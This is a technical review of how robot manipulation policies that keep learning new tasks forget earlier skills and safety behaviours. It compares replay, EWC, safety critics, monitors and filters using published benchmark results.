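# Safety-aware continual learning for robot manipulation

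## What is a robot that keeps learning, and what checks its behaviour?

Robot manipulation is the use of robot arms to grasp, move and work on objects. In much current research, a trained neural network controls the arm. To add a task, operators collect examples of it and train the same network further. Continual learning repeats this process for tasks that arrive in sequence, with little or no access to the data from earlier tasks. Each round of training can damage what the model learned earlier, including safe behaviour such as slowing down near a hand or stopping when something goes wrong.

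Suppose a robot arm in a shared kitchen first learns to put cups away. Because people work beside it, it is also trained to move slowly near hands and to stop when somebody reaches into the cupboard. A month later, its owners train it to cut bread with a knife, which requires a firm grip and downward force. The cup task may now go wrong in several ways. The arm may drop cups, which anyone will notice. It may still put them away neatly but no longer slow down near hands, which a count of cups put away will not show. Or it may make the cutting motion when told to "put the cup away".

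Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expert Replay*, produced something close to the last case in simulation. They trained a robot to place a bowl on a stove and then to place it on a cabinet. Although the second round of training included a small store of stove examples, the robot afterwards put the bowl on the cabinet when told to put it on the stove, in 47 of 50 trials in one training run and 49 of 50 in another. The same confusion between a cup and a knife would be dangerous.

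### The policy and how it learns

A policy is the learned function that turns a robot's sensor readings and instruction into actions. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, write it as π_θ(a_t | o_≤t, l), the probability of action a_t at time t given the camera images and joint readings up to that moment, o_≤t, and the written instruction, l. The subscript θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

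Most robot policies of this kind learn from demonstrations. A person steers the arm through the task many times, and training adjusts θ until the policy gives high probability to the actions the person took. This is called behaviour cloning. Its training objective has no separate term for safety, so a detour around a hand and a detour around a cereal box are both movements to copy. If the bread-cutting demonstrations contain no hands, they give the network no examples of how to move around hands.

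Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The robot acts, a reward function scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Failures are part of the method, which is one reason researchers do so much of it in simulation.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Li and colleagues describe three parts: a visual encoder that turns images into numerical features, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the commands, often as a "chunk" of several future actions. The first two parts are trained on web images and text before training on robot demonstrations begins. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. In the kitchen, a single VLA would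 handle both cups and knives. When both are on the same counter, the instruction may be the only input that distinguishes the tasks, so the robot could perform the wrong one if the next round of training weakens the link between words and motion.

### Writing a safety limit down

The usual way to state a safety requirement in reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, build it up from the ordinary decision process, which has four parts: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability p(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after action a in state s, and the reward r(s, a). The constrained version adds a cost C(s, a), a number that records how far an action or state breaks a safety limit, and a ceiling d. The policy should then

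maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ_t γ^t C(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d.

The robot should collect as much reward as possible on average while keeping its average total cost at or below d. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. A robot can have several costs, each with its own limit. In one of the simulated tests that Coursey and colleagues built, an arm closes taps, pushes buttons and shuts drawers while a coffee mug stands in the way. The cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, up to 90 for a mug lying on its side. For the kitchen arm, the cost could be 1 at each step when the blade is within ten centimetres of a hand, and 0 otherwise.

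With a single score, a robot could make up for a near miss by cutting enough bread quickly. The separate limit on cost, d, prevents this in theory, but many training methods subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight. The weight rises while the average cost is above d and falls while it is below. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that this weight tends to oscillate during training and that the method keeps cost within the limit only on average.

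Coursey and colleagues add two conditions for a sequence of tasks. The current policy's expected reward on every earlier task must be within a tolerance ε of what the best policy for that task achieved. Its expected cost on the current task and every earlier one must stay under that task's ceiling. A policy can meet the reward condition but break the cost condition, like the arm that still puts every cup away but no longer slows down near hands.

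A ceiling on average cost is a soft constraint. If the ceiling d is 1 and a policy has a cost of 0 in ninety-nine episodes and 80 in one, its average is 0.8, so it complies even though one episode's cost was far above the ceiling. A hard constraint must hold at every moment, for instance "the distance between blade and hand never falls below ten centimetres". In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) place a third level between these, a constraint that holds with at least a stated probability p, which becomes a hard constraint when p = 1. They also note that robots often mix the levels, with hard limits on motor commands and softer ones on the states the robot may enter.

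Soft limits suit exploration in simulation and violations from which the robot can recover, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). Hard limits suit cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, but they need an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and they often make the robot more cautious than it needs to be. The review advises using soft limits to shape training and hard limits to filter commands when the robot runs. Coursey and colleagues point out that a robot that keeps learning under a hard limit must never forget the safety-critical behaviour. Partly for that reason, they study soft limits, so their experiments measure how much safety the robot loses on average after an update and cannot establish that a violation will never occur.

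### Why new training damages old behaviour, and three remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard explanation, which is that the same weights serve all tasks, and training on task B changes them to reduce B's error, including weights that task A depended on. The problem does not arise when the data for both tasks are available together, because training can then adjust the weights to suit both.

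*Continual Learning for Generative AI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the remedies into three types: penalties on change, replay of old data, and additions to the network.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed, belongs to the first family. It rests on the observation that a large network has many settings of its weights that perform equally well, so a good solution for the new task probably exists close to the old one. Training minimises

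L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_old,i)².

L_new is the error on the new task, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ_old,i is its value at the end of the old task. λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. F_i is the importance of weight i, estimated by measuring how strongly a tiny change in the weight alters the log-probability of the network's output on each of a set of samples from the old task, then squaring the results and averaging them.

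With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.2 adds ½ × 10 × 0.2² = 0.2 to the training loss if F_i = 10, and ½ × 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.002 if F_i = 0.1. The less important weight could move by 2, ten times as far, for the same penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value and is stiffer for weights that mattered more. When they gave every weight the same stiffness on a series of digit-recognition tasks, the network kept much of its performance on the first task but could not learn the second properly.

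EWC's measure of importance, F_i, can underrate weights that matter for safety. It measures how much each weight influences the network's outputs, but only in the sampled old-task situations. Coursey and colleagues, for example, used the final training episode of each task. If no hand came near the kitchen arm in that episode, weights that matter only near hands receive a low F_i, and knife training can change them almost freely.

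Other penalties act on the policy's outputs. Chen and colleagues keep a copy of the previous policy with fixed weights and pair images from the new task with old instructions. They penalise the new policy wherever its response to these pairs differs from the copy's. For example, if the arm sees a knife and a loaf but is told to "put the cup away", it should respond as it would have before training on the new task. They add that this preserves the old response but does not guarantee that it was right.

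Experience replay, the second remedy, mixes stored samples from earlier tasks into the training data of a new task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes a basic version that stores a fixed number of randomly chosen samples from each task (1,000 in its main experiments, about a fifth of each task's data). For the large pretrained policies in that work, replay prevented most forgetting, while EWC barely helped.

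Chen and colleagues prove that replay cannot directly supervise situations that nobody stored. If two policies respond identically to every pairing of observation and instruction in the training mix, but differently to an old instruction in some situation outside it, their expected training loss is the same. The loss therefore cannot separate them, and drawing the stored samples more often changes nothing. The network may still generalise correctly to the missing situations; the proof shows only that replay does not enforce it. *PHASER* (2026) finds a further problem with random storage: uniform sampling under-represents brief but critical parts of a manipulation task. The half-second in which the kitchen arm halts before a hand is such a part, and a small buffer could easily miss it.

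The third remedy freezes the old weights and trains only new parts added to the network for each task. With large models, these are usually small add-ons, such as the low-rank weight updates known as LoRA. This protects old knowledge from being overwritten, but something has to select the right part for each situation, which Guo and colleagues identify as a main difficulty of the approach. An arm that loads its knife module when given a cup instruction is dangerous even though it has forgotten nothing. *RIFAR* (2026) also notes that an add-on's small size does not prevent forgetting, because later tasks can overwrite earlier ones if they all train the same add-on.

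### Where safety can sit

All three remedies act on the policy. Safe behaviour may come from the policy, but it may also come from a separate risk check, which is any component that can flag, change, veto or stop a robot's action.

| Where safety sits | What it reads | What it can do | Can training alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own weights | Images, joint readings, instruction | Choose a safe action, slow down, refuse, stop | Yes, at every update |
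| Safety critic or constraint model | The state or image; a critic also reads the proposed action | Score the risk, reject an action, steer training | Yes, unless frozen |
| Failure monitor | The episode so far, often through the policy's internal features | Raise an alarm, so that the robot stops or a person takes over | Its own weights only if someone retrains it; its input changes with the policy |
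| Action filter | The proposed command and the current state | Replace an unsafe command with a nearby safe one | Not if its rule is fixed |
| Fixed hardware limits | Motor quantities such as torque and speed | Cap or cut the motion | No |

Training safety into the policy's weights requires no extra component at run time, and the safe behaviour can be subtle because the policy reads the whole scene. ShieldVLA takes this approach. During fine-tuning, a learned critic marks the situations from which the robot can still stay safe. In those situations, training follows the task reward; elsewhere, it pushes the policy's actions towards safety. The robot then runs on the policy alone. *VLSA* (2025) criticises such policies because no explicit mechanism enforces a boundary while the robot moves. Continual learning adds another concern, because the next round of training, which may be plain cloning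 of bread-cutting demonstrations, changes the same weights that the safe behaviour depends on.

A safety critic predicts the future cost, or the chance of a safety failure, of an action in a state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define theirs by a recursion. Let I(s) be 1 if state s is already a failure, such as a dropped object, and 0 if not. Then

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[ Q_safe(s', a') ],

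where s' is the next state and a' the action that the policy takes there. With γ_safe = 0.9, an action that leads with certainty to a drop one step later scores 0.9, and one that leads to a drop three steps later scores about 0.73. At run time the system discards any action whose score exceeds a threshold.

Because of the a' in the recursion, the score describes the risk of an action given how this policy will act afterwards. If training changes that later behaviour, a frozen critic still returns the risk under the old behaviour. Tayal and Nambi kept training their critic alongside the policy so that its scores would stay calibrated as the policy changed.

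A constraint model evaluates the present state rather than the future. Tayal and Nambi use one to provide the critic's training signal. A frozen vision-language model rates each camera frame on a few set questions, and a simple calibration turns the ratings into a safety margin that is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. The questions cover distance to the nearest obstacle, contact and room to manoeuvre for their mobile robots, and proximity and overlap for their tabletop arm. They don't cover whether the object in the gripper is sharp.

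A failure monitor watches an episode and raises an alarm when the task seems likely to fail. *SAFE* (2025) presents one for VLAs, in which a small network takes the numerical features from the policy's last internal layer, just before they become actions, and turns them into a failure score updated throughout the episode. The method uses successful runs to set the alarm threshold. If the operator accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, at most about one successful run in twenty should trigger the alarm. This guarantee depends on new runs resembling the ones used for calibration, and it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses.

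Here a policy update can do harm even if the monitor is unchanged. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, as a VLA learns new tasks in sequence, its features drift most in the layers that combine modalities and those that produce actions, while the visual encoder stays comparatively stable. SAFE reads features from the network's late layers. The drift means that a frozen monitor receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, though it does not prove that the alarms go wrong.

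An action filter sits between the policy and the motors. *VLSA* adds one to an existing VLA without any training. A typical rule sets a minimum distance that must hold at every instant, and the filter changes the command as little as possible whenever the rule would be broken. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains that such limits often go into an external component because hard constraints are difficult to learn. Training the policy doesn't change a fixed rule, but the rule may not cover a new situation. For example, a filter that models the gripper and a cup has the wrong shape for a gripper with a twenty-centimetre blade. Keeping the filter fixed is a design choice, and Brunke and colleagues allow new data to update the safety filter as well as the policy.

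Hardware limits are the crudest and most stable protection. A cap on motor torque or joint speed applies whatever the policy outputs, and fine-tuning doesn't change it. But the cap doesn't adapt to the task. A force limit that prevents injury when the robot holds a cup may do little when it holds a knife, which can cut at low force.

An update to the policy can therefore damage the policy's safe behaviour or make the risk checks wrong, and either can happen without the other. Many settings of the weights give the same performance, so after knife training the kitchen arm could handle cups exactly as before, but with internal features so different that its monitor raises alarms at random. It could also stop moving cautiously near hands while a fixed filter still enforces the minimum distance.

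## How much do robot policies forget, and what prevents it?

Most studies of forgetting in robot policies measure how often the robot still completes an old task after learning new ones. Results range from almost complete forgetting to none, sometimes for policies of similar size. Most of this variation comes from whether training revisits the old tasks and whether the robot learns from demonstrations or from its own attempts.

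### Measuring forgetting

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the simulated benchmark that much of this research uses. It has 130 tasks, each with a written instruction and 50 human demonstrations. Three suites of ten tasks each vary one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl starts in different places. LIBERO-Object changes the object, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and layout but changes what the robot should do with them. The other 100 tasks mix these changes, and ten long ones among them form a fourth suite, LIBERO-Long, also known as LIBERO-10. An attempt succeeds, and the simulation ends, as soon as a logical condition such as On(bowl, plate) becomes true.

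The standard measure of forgetting is negative backward transfer (NBT). Let c_k,τ be the success rate on task k after training has reached task τ, in a sequence of K tasks. Then

NBT_k = 1/(K − k) · Σ_{τ=k+1..K} (c_k,k − c_k,τ).

Suppose a robot's success rate on its first task is 0.9 straight after training, 0.7 after it learns a second task and 0.5 after a third. The losses are 0.2 and 0.4, so the NBT for the first task is their average, 0.3. The score for the whole sequence is the average NBT across tasks. Zero means no forgetting on average, and a negative score means that performance on old tasks improved on average.

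Some studies compare only the first and last success rates, which would give 0.4 here. Others reverse the sign and use a scale of 0 to 100, which would give −40. The numbers are therefore only roughly comparable between studies.

### Pretrained policies with a store of old examples

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* compares two pretrained VLAs, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, with three small policies. The VLAs have about 3 billion parameters each. The small policies have 15 to 26 million and were trained from scratch, except for a pretrained language encoder. Each policy was trained separately on four suites of ten tasks, learning the tasks in a fixed order from demonstrations. From the second task on, half of the training samples came from the new task and half from a replay store of earlier tasks' data. The store held 10, 100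 or 1,000 time steps per earlier task, which is about 0.2, 2 or 20 per cent of that task's data.

With 20 per cent replay, GR00T had an average success rate of 0.919 and forgetting of 0.027; Pi0 had 0.768 and −0.016; and BC-Transformer, one of the small policies, had 0.585 and 0.245. The success rates seem to be measured just after training on each task, not at the end of the sequence. One run without replay had a success rate of 0.910 and forgetting of 0.696, which would be impossible if the success rate were a final average.

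Forgetting rose steeply as the store shrank. These are averages over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites:

| Policy | NBT, 0.2% replay | NBT, 2% replay | NBT, 20% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.583 | 0.117 | 0.001 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.747 | 0.184 | 0.016 |
| BC-Diffusion Policy | 0.780 | 0.520 | 0.102 |
| BC-Transformer | 0.710 | 0.463 | 0.262 |
| BC-ViT | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.189 |

With 2 per cent replay, the VLAs forgot much less than the small policies but still lost 12 to 18 percentage points on average. On LIBERO-10, where scenes differ more from task to task, GR00T lost 52 points and Pi0 lost 23. Forgetting came close to zero only with the largest replay store, so the results do not support the paper's summary, which describes zero forgetting with as little as 2 per cent replay.

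Without replay, pretraining gave little protection. On LIBERO-Object, Pi0's forgetting was 0.696 with plain sequential training, 0.608 with EWC, and −0.007 with 20 per cent replay. For GR00T, EWC made new tasks harder to learn, cutting the success rate from 0.964 to 0.826, and forgetting was slightly higher than with plain training (0.766 against 0.752).

To isolate the effect of pretraining, the same study trained three versions of Pi0: one pretrained on images, text and robot data, one on images and text only, and one from scratch. With the largest replay store, none of them forgot much (−0.032, 0.016 and −0.039), but their success rates differed more (0.863, 0.899 and 0.655). So with plenty of replay, pretraining mainly helped the policy learn the tasks. It made a difference to forgetting with the ten-sample store, where the version pretrained on robot data could still partly complete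 some old tasks. Among versions trained from scratch, forgetting was 0.110 for the smallest and −0.052 for the largest, so some of the gap between VLAs and small policies is probably due to size rather than pretraining.

In 2023 experiments with much smaller networks, Liu and colleagues found that basic supervised pretraining could make later sequential learning worse.

### Skills that return after a little practice

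A policy that fails at an old task may still contain most of what it needs to do that task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models* tests this on Pi0 in two steps. The first locates the damage by swapping the vision-language and action parts between the policy saved after task k and the one saved after task k + 1. In all four suites, the newer vision-language part hurt performance on task k more than the newer action part did. Much of the robot's movement skill had survived, but the internal signals the action part received had changed.

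Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Constraints for Continual Vision-Language-Action Alignment*, describe a similar change. After their policy was trained on a second task, its attention during the first task spread from the relevant objects to the background. They argue that replay and EWC do not preserve the links between words and image regions well enough. Their method therefore keeps a frozen copy of the earlier policy and trains the new policy to match the copy's internal features on stored examples.

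In the second step, the experimenters took the vision-language part from after task k + 1 and trained on task k again. Pi0 returned to its earlier peak in 6 to 11 per cent of the original training steps, or roughly 600 to 1,050 steps out of 10,000. BC-Transformer needed 1.4 to 1.9 times the original number of steps on three suites and a third of the original number on LIBERO-Goal. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* concludes that the large policy had kept much of the old knowledge and needed only a little training to use it again.

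This is good news for maintenance, but the retraining used the old task's complete dataset, which continual learning usually assumes is no longer available, and it came after only one further task. Somebody must also notice the loss first, and until then the kitchen arm works with the damaged policy. The experiment measured only success, so it does not show whether a habit such as slowing down near hands would return as quickly as the ability to put away a cup.

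### Ten tasks on real arms

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to the simulated evidence. Tasks within a LIBERO suite resemble one another, so learning one disturbs the others less than it would in practice. Pretraining data often include the benchmark tasks, so a policy may be using skills it had before the sequence began. Earlier studies also calculated the scaling of robot commands from all the tasks, including those the robot had not yet encountered.

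Their own test used π0.5, a VLA with about 2.7 billion weights, on two real robot arms. Five tasks needed one arm: stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Five others needed both arms, including putting cola cans in a box and folding a T-shirt. The team recorded 500 demonstrations for each one-arm task and 300 for each two-arm task. They scored attempts from 0 to 100, with partial credit for intermediate steps.

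Plain sequential training erased most of the earlier skills. At the end of the one-arm sequence, old tasks scored 81.0 points lower on average than just after the robot had learned them, and the robot scored 0 at hanging the cup. The average drop in the two-arm sequence was 68.6 points. With replay, old tasks improved slightly, by 1.5 and 1.9 points, and the final average was 97.2 in both sequences. Training on all five tasks together for the same total number of steps reached only about 83.

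Without replay, Pi0 and GR00T lost 56 to 76 points in simulation, close to their losses on the real arms. There is therefore little evidence for Zhu and colleagues' claim that real data cause more forgetting than simulation had suggested. Replay prevents most of the forgetting in both settings. The real-arm results come from one training seed, so small differences are weak evidence.

Replay percentages mean different things in these studies. Zhu and colleagues stored whole demonstrations, and all earlier tasks shared the 20 per cent total. By the fifth one-arm task, they stored 25 demonstrations for each earlier task. When they cut the total to 0.2 per cent, they still kept at least one full demonstration per task, and the average loss was only 9 points. In the LIBERO experiments, 0.2 per cent meant ten separate time steps per task, and forgetting was severe. Ten random time steps cannot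 cover every phase of a movement, as a single complete demonstration does.

How often training draws on the store also matters. The loss was 21.1 points when one batch in twenty came from old tasks, but it disappeared when the share rose to one in five. At one in two, performance on old tasks improved by 8.7 points, but the robot learned new tasks less well. A sequence that alternated between one-arm and two-arm tasks needed a different setting. Training on one-arm tasks weakened the commands to the idle arm, and two-arm skills degraded severely with one batch in five from old tasks. The researchers reduced the average loss to 2.7 points by raising the share of old-task batches to 30 per cent and drawing two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm examples.

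### The scale of the robot's commands

In September 2026, largely the same team showed that this success also depended on a preprocessing step. A VLA usually outputs scaled numbers, not physical movements. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, give the usual rule for an action a:

scaled a = 2 (a − q_0.01) / (q_0.99 − q_0.01) − 1.

Here q_0.01 and q_0.99 are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that action in some reference data, and the formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The robot reverses the formula to turn the network's output into a movement. Suppose the percentiles for one joint are −0.02 and 0.02 radians per step. An output of 0.5 then moves the joint 0.01 radians. If an update replaces the reference data and the percentiles become −0.08 and 0.08, the same output moves the joint 0.04 radians, four times as far, although no weight in the network has changed.

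Hong and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the reference data, all with replay, on two orderings of the one-arm tasks and two of the two-arm tasks. Their own method, foresight action normalization (FAN), takes the percentiles from eight calibration recordings that cover the robot's expected range of motion. The team makes the recordings before the first task and then keeps the percentiles fixed. In the table, backward transfer is the change in the score on old tasks by the end of the sequence. Forward transfer is the score on a new task just after learning it, minus the score of a policy trained on that task alone.

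| Source of the scaling | Final average score | Backward transfer | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 62.0 | −6.3 | −25.6 |
| First task's data, kept fixed | 77.0 | 0.4 | −13.4 |
| Own data in training, first task's data when running | 25.9 | −1.4 | −75.6 |
| Recalculated at every stage | 59.0 | −22.7 | −12.7 |
| FAN | 95.3 | 0.1 | 9.1 |

Zhu and colleagues used the fixed first-task scaling to get their reported 97.2. It worked when the one-arm sequence began with stacking bowls. When the sequence began with pressing a button, the final average fell to 45.7, because some joints barely move in that task and the scaling turned later movements into numbers up to 12 times larger than under FAN. Too wide a range also hurts performance. Stretching FAN's range by a factor of 2.5 lowered the final average by about 24 points. Replay can therefore fail because of the scaling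 rather than the choice of stored examples.

### Learning from the robot's own attempts

*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between three universities and Sony AI, reports almost no forgetting without replay. The robot learns in simulation through reinforcement learning. It tries a task in groups of eight attempts, each scored 1 for success or 0 for failure, and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. Training changes the network only through LoRA, which adds the product of two much thinner matrices to each large weight matrix.

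The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter VLA and sequences of five LIBERO tasks. On the Spatial tasks, average success rose from 56.9 per cent before the sequence to 81.2 per cent after it, with forgetting of 0.3 percentage points. Forgetting was 1.0 points on the Object tasks and −2.4 on the long ones. Success also rose on five Spatial tasks that the robot never practised, from 51.5 to 57.1 per cent. EWC had little forgetting to prevent here and slowed learning, so final success was 66.1 per cent. Forgetting was similarly low with other VLAs, simulators and task orders, and retention was good in a 30-task sequence.

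They then changed one part of the method at a time. Training on demonstrations instead of the robot's own attempts raised forgetting from 0.3 to 78.7 points and cut success on the unpractised tasks to 1.1 per cent. Forgetting was 40.9 points when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and 11.4 points when they replaced the VLA with a 12-million-weight network.

Hu and colleagues attribute the first result to a difference in which actions each method can strengthen. Behaviour cloning raises the probability of whatever the demonstrator did, even if the policy would almost never have done it, and this can require a large change. Reinforcement learning strengthens only actions that the policy already tries, so the policy's behaviour changes gradually.

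LoRA's "rank" limits how many independent directions of change each update can contain. Raising the rank from 32 to 512 changed forgetting by only 0.6 points, even though the updates then had about as many directions on average as those from full training. Full training differed in that it concentrated very complex changes in a few layers and made changes about ten times larger overall. LoRA did not protect the policy by itself, since forgetting was severe when the team combined it with demonstrations.

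These results are for tasks the robot could already partly do, because the team chose training tasks with a starting success rate that was neither near zero nor near the maximum. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the robot learns nothing from them. A kitchen arm that has never cut bread would probably need demonstrations first, and the severe forgetting occurred during training on demonstrations. Most of the sequences used 10,240 attempts per task, which would be slow and potentially dangerous on a real arm with a knife.

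### Why the conclusions differ

The studies' findings contradict one another less than their titles do. Positive numbers are percentage points or score points lost on old tasks, and negative numbers are gains.

| Study and setting | What the robot learned from | Loss without replay | Loss with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Pi0 on LIBERO-Object | Demonstrations | 69.6 | −0.7 |
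| Zhu and colleagues, real one-arm tasks | Demonstrations | 81.0 | −1.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, LIBERO-Spatial | Demonstrations | 78.7 | Not reported |
| Hu and colleagues, LIBERO-Spatial | Own attempts, with LoRA | 0.3 | 0.6 |

All three studies found severe forgetting when a large policy learned from demonstrations and never saw the old tasks again. Pretrained VLAs showed "surprising resistance" to forgetting when they were trained with replay. The "simple recipe" that needs no replay applies to reinforcement learning on partly familiar tasks. For a team that adds tasks by recording demonstrations, as the kitchen arm's owners do, the evidence favours keeping complete demonstrations of every old task and leaving the scaling of commands unchanged. It gives little reason to rely on pretraining alone or on EWC.

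### Low forgetting after little learning

A low forgetting score can result from poor learning, since a policy cannot forget a skill it never learned. In the FAN experiments, the mismatched scaling showed little forgetting, with backward transfer of −1.4, but its final average was only 25.9 because the robot had barely learned the later tasks. Similarly, Pi0 trained from scratch had the lowest forgetting of the three Pi0 versions and by far the lowest success.

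NBT also excludes any ability lost before its baseline, which is measured after the robot has trained on each task. The small network that Hu and colleagues tested fell from a success rate of 66.8 per cent on the training tasks to 13.1 per cent, but its NBT was only 11.4 points because most of the loss came before the baseline was measured.

Forgetting scores can also make good learners look worse, because those policies have higher initial success rates. With the ten-sample store on LIBERO-10, GR00T and BC-Transformer both lost about nine tenths of what they had learned. But GR00T's forgetting was 0.766 and BC-Transformer's was 0.339, because GR00T had started at 0.851 and BC-Transformer at 0.367. Dividing each loss by the initial success rate corrects for this. The final success rate should still be reported alongside the corrected score, since a policy that starts and ends at 0.1 gets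 a perfect score.

### What a success rate leaves out

None of the four VLA studies reports collisions, drops or contact force as a separate result. Zhu and colleagues come closest, deducting half a point for knocking over the target bowl or a cola can and another half for badly crushing the box that holds the cans, but they report these deductions only as part of the task score. Placing two cans is worth four points, so a robot that places both and crushes the box scores 87.5 out of 100. With replay, the final score on this task was 97.5. If that is an average of ten attempts, as in Hong and colleagues' experiments, it could mean one missed step or two accidents.

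LIBERO's success conditions contain even less information. On(bowl, plate) is true whether the arm lowered the bowl gently or swept a mug off the table on the way. The simulation ends as soon as the condition holds, so it also omits the arm's withdrawal. An old task that now fails is scored the same whether the arm stays still or throws the bowl. The reward in Hu and colleagues' experiments has the same limit. When all eight attempts succeed, they earn the same reward, so training does not favor the careful ones.

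A success rate can even rise when a robot loses a safe behaviour. Suppose the kitchen arm tries to put away cups in 100 trials, but in ten of them it halts for a person's hand and runs out of time, so its success rate is 0.90. If knife training erases this behaviour and the arm finishes all 100 trials, its success rate rises to 1.00. Its forgetting score is then −0.10, which counts as an improvement on the old task.

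## Does remembering a task mean remembering its safety limits?

Answering this question requires an experiment that measures safety separately from success while a robot learns several tasks in sequence. Coursey and colleagues at Vanderbilt University did this in April 2026 with one simulated arm and two simulated running robots. They found that methods designed to prevent forgetting did little to keep the robots within their safety limits. One of their own methods cut violations sharply, but its success rate on the arm was only 14 per cent. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2025), in *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control*, had already tested that method, but only on the running robots.

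### The formal problem

Let V(π, κ, s) be the expected discounted reward that policy π collects on task κ when it starts from state s, and let J(π, κ, s) be its expected discounted cost. While the robot trains on task τ, the 2026 study's definition of safe continual reinforcement learning calls for the policy π that

maximises V(π, τ, s)

subject to V(π, κ, s) ≥ V(π*_κ, κ, s) − ε for every earlier task κ,

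and J(π, κ, s) ≤ d_κ for every earlier task κ and for τ itself.

Here π*_κ is the best policy the robot reached on task κ, ε is how much reward it may lose on an old task, and d_κ is the cost ceiling for task κ.

Suppose the kitchen arm's best policy for putting away cups had a reward of 100 and a cost of 2, with ε = 5 and a cost ceiling of 25. After knife training, a policy with a reward of 97 and a cost of 24 on the cup task still meets both conditions. The definition therefore permits a robot to become much less careful, as long as it stays under the ceiling.

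Coursey and colleagues assume that tasks change abruptly and that the robot knows when they do. They measure forgetting by comparing the robot's first 20 episodes after returning to a task with the last 20 of its previous visit, then dividing the difference by its total improvement on that task. Total cost is the sum of the costs during training on a task, divided by the number of visits.

The definition concerns the current policy's cost on every earlier task, but this measure totals the cost only on the task being trained at the time. No table in the study gives, for example, the cost on the tap task of a policy that has just finished learning the button task. The nearest evidence is a set of cost curves around the task changes.

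### Two ways to add safety to EWC

Both of the group's algorithms start from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. They add elastic weight consolidation, the penalty on changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Safe EWC then works as follows:

1. The robot acts, and the simulator returns a reward r and a cost C for that step.
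2. The algorithm replaces the reward with r − βC, where β sets how heavily cost counts.
3. PPO updates the policy to collect more of this reduced reward. From the second task on, the EWC penalty limits changes to important weights.
4. At the end of the task, the algorithm stores the weights and estimates the importance of each one from the final episode.

The policy learns each task under the reduced reward, so its weights at the end of the task should encode careful behaviour along with the skill. EWC should then protect both.

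Coursey and colleagues set β to 5 by dividing the highest reward that PPO with EWC reached in the 2025 experiments by its highest cost. They warned that a badly chosen β could make a robot ignore safety or focus on it too much, but said they had not encountered this problem.

Cost-Fisher EWC (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone and changes the estimate of each weight's importance:

F_i ≈ (1/N) Σ_n [1 / (c_n + 1)] · (∂ log π(a_n | s_n) / ∂θ_i)².

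N is the number of samples from the old task, and c_n is the cost recorded with sample n. Ordinary EWC uses the same formula without the factor 1/(c_n + 1). If the cost is a mug's tilt in degrees, a sample with the mug upright counts in full, one with a tilt of 9 degrees counts a tenth as much, and one with the mug on its side counts 1/91 as much. The factor is meant to protect the network weights that produce safe actions and leave those that produce unsafe ones free to change.

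### Running robots with a speed limit

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner and Ant is a four-legged one. Both earn reward for running forward, and each time step above a speed limit counts as one safety violation. The limit is about 3.2 metres per second for HalfCheetah and 2.6 for Ant. Training has eight stages of a million time steps each. Between stages, the experimenters remove or restore some of the legs, so the robot has to learn a different way of moving under the same limit.

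The comparison includes constrained policy optimization (CPO), a safe reinforcement learning method with no protection against forgetting. CPO picks each update so that its estimate of the total cost stays under the ceiling. These are averages over five random seeds:

| Method | HalfCheetah forgetting | HalfCheetah cost | Ant forgetting | Ant cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.242 | 7,368 | 0.022 | 9,181 |
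| CPO | 0.588 | 496 | 0.303 | 886 |
| PPO+EWC | 0.242 | 6,423 | 0.008 | 11,062 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 0.051 | 312 |
| CF-EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 0.006 | 11,209 |

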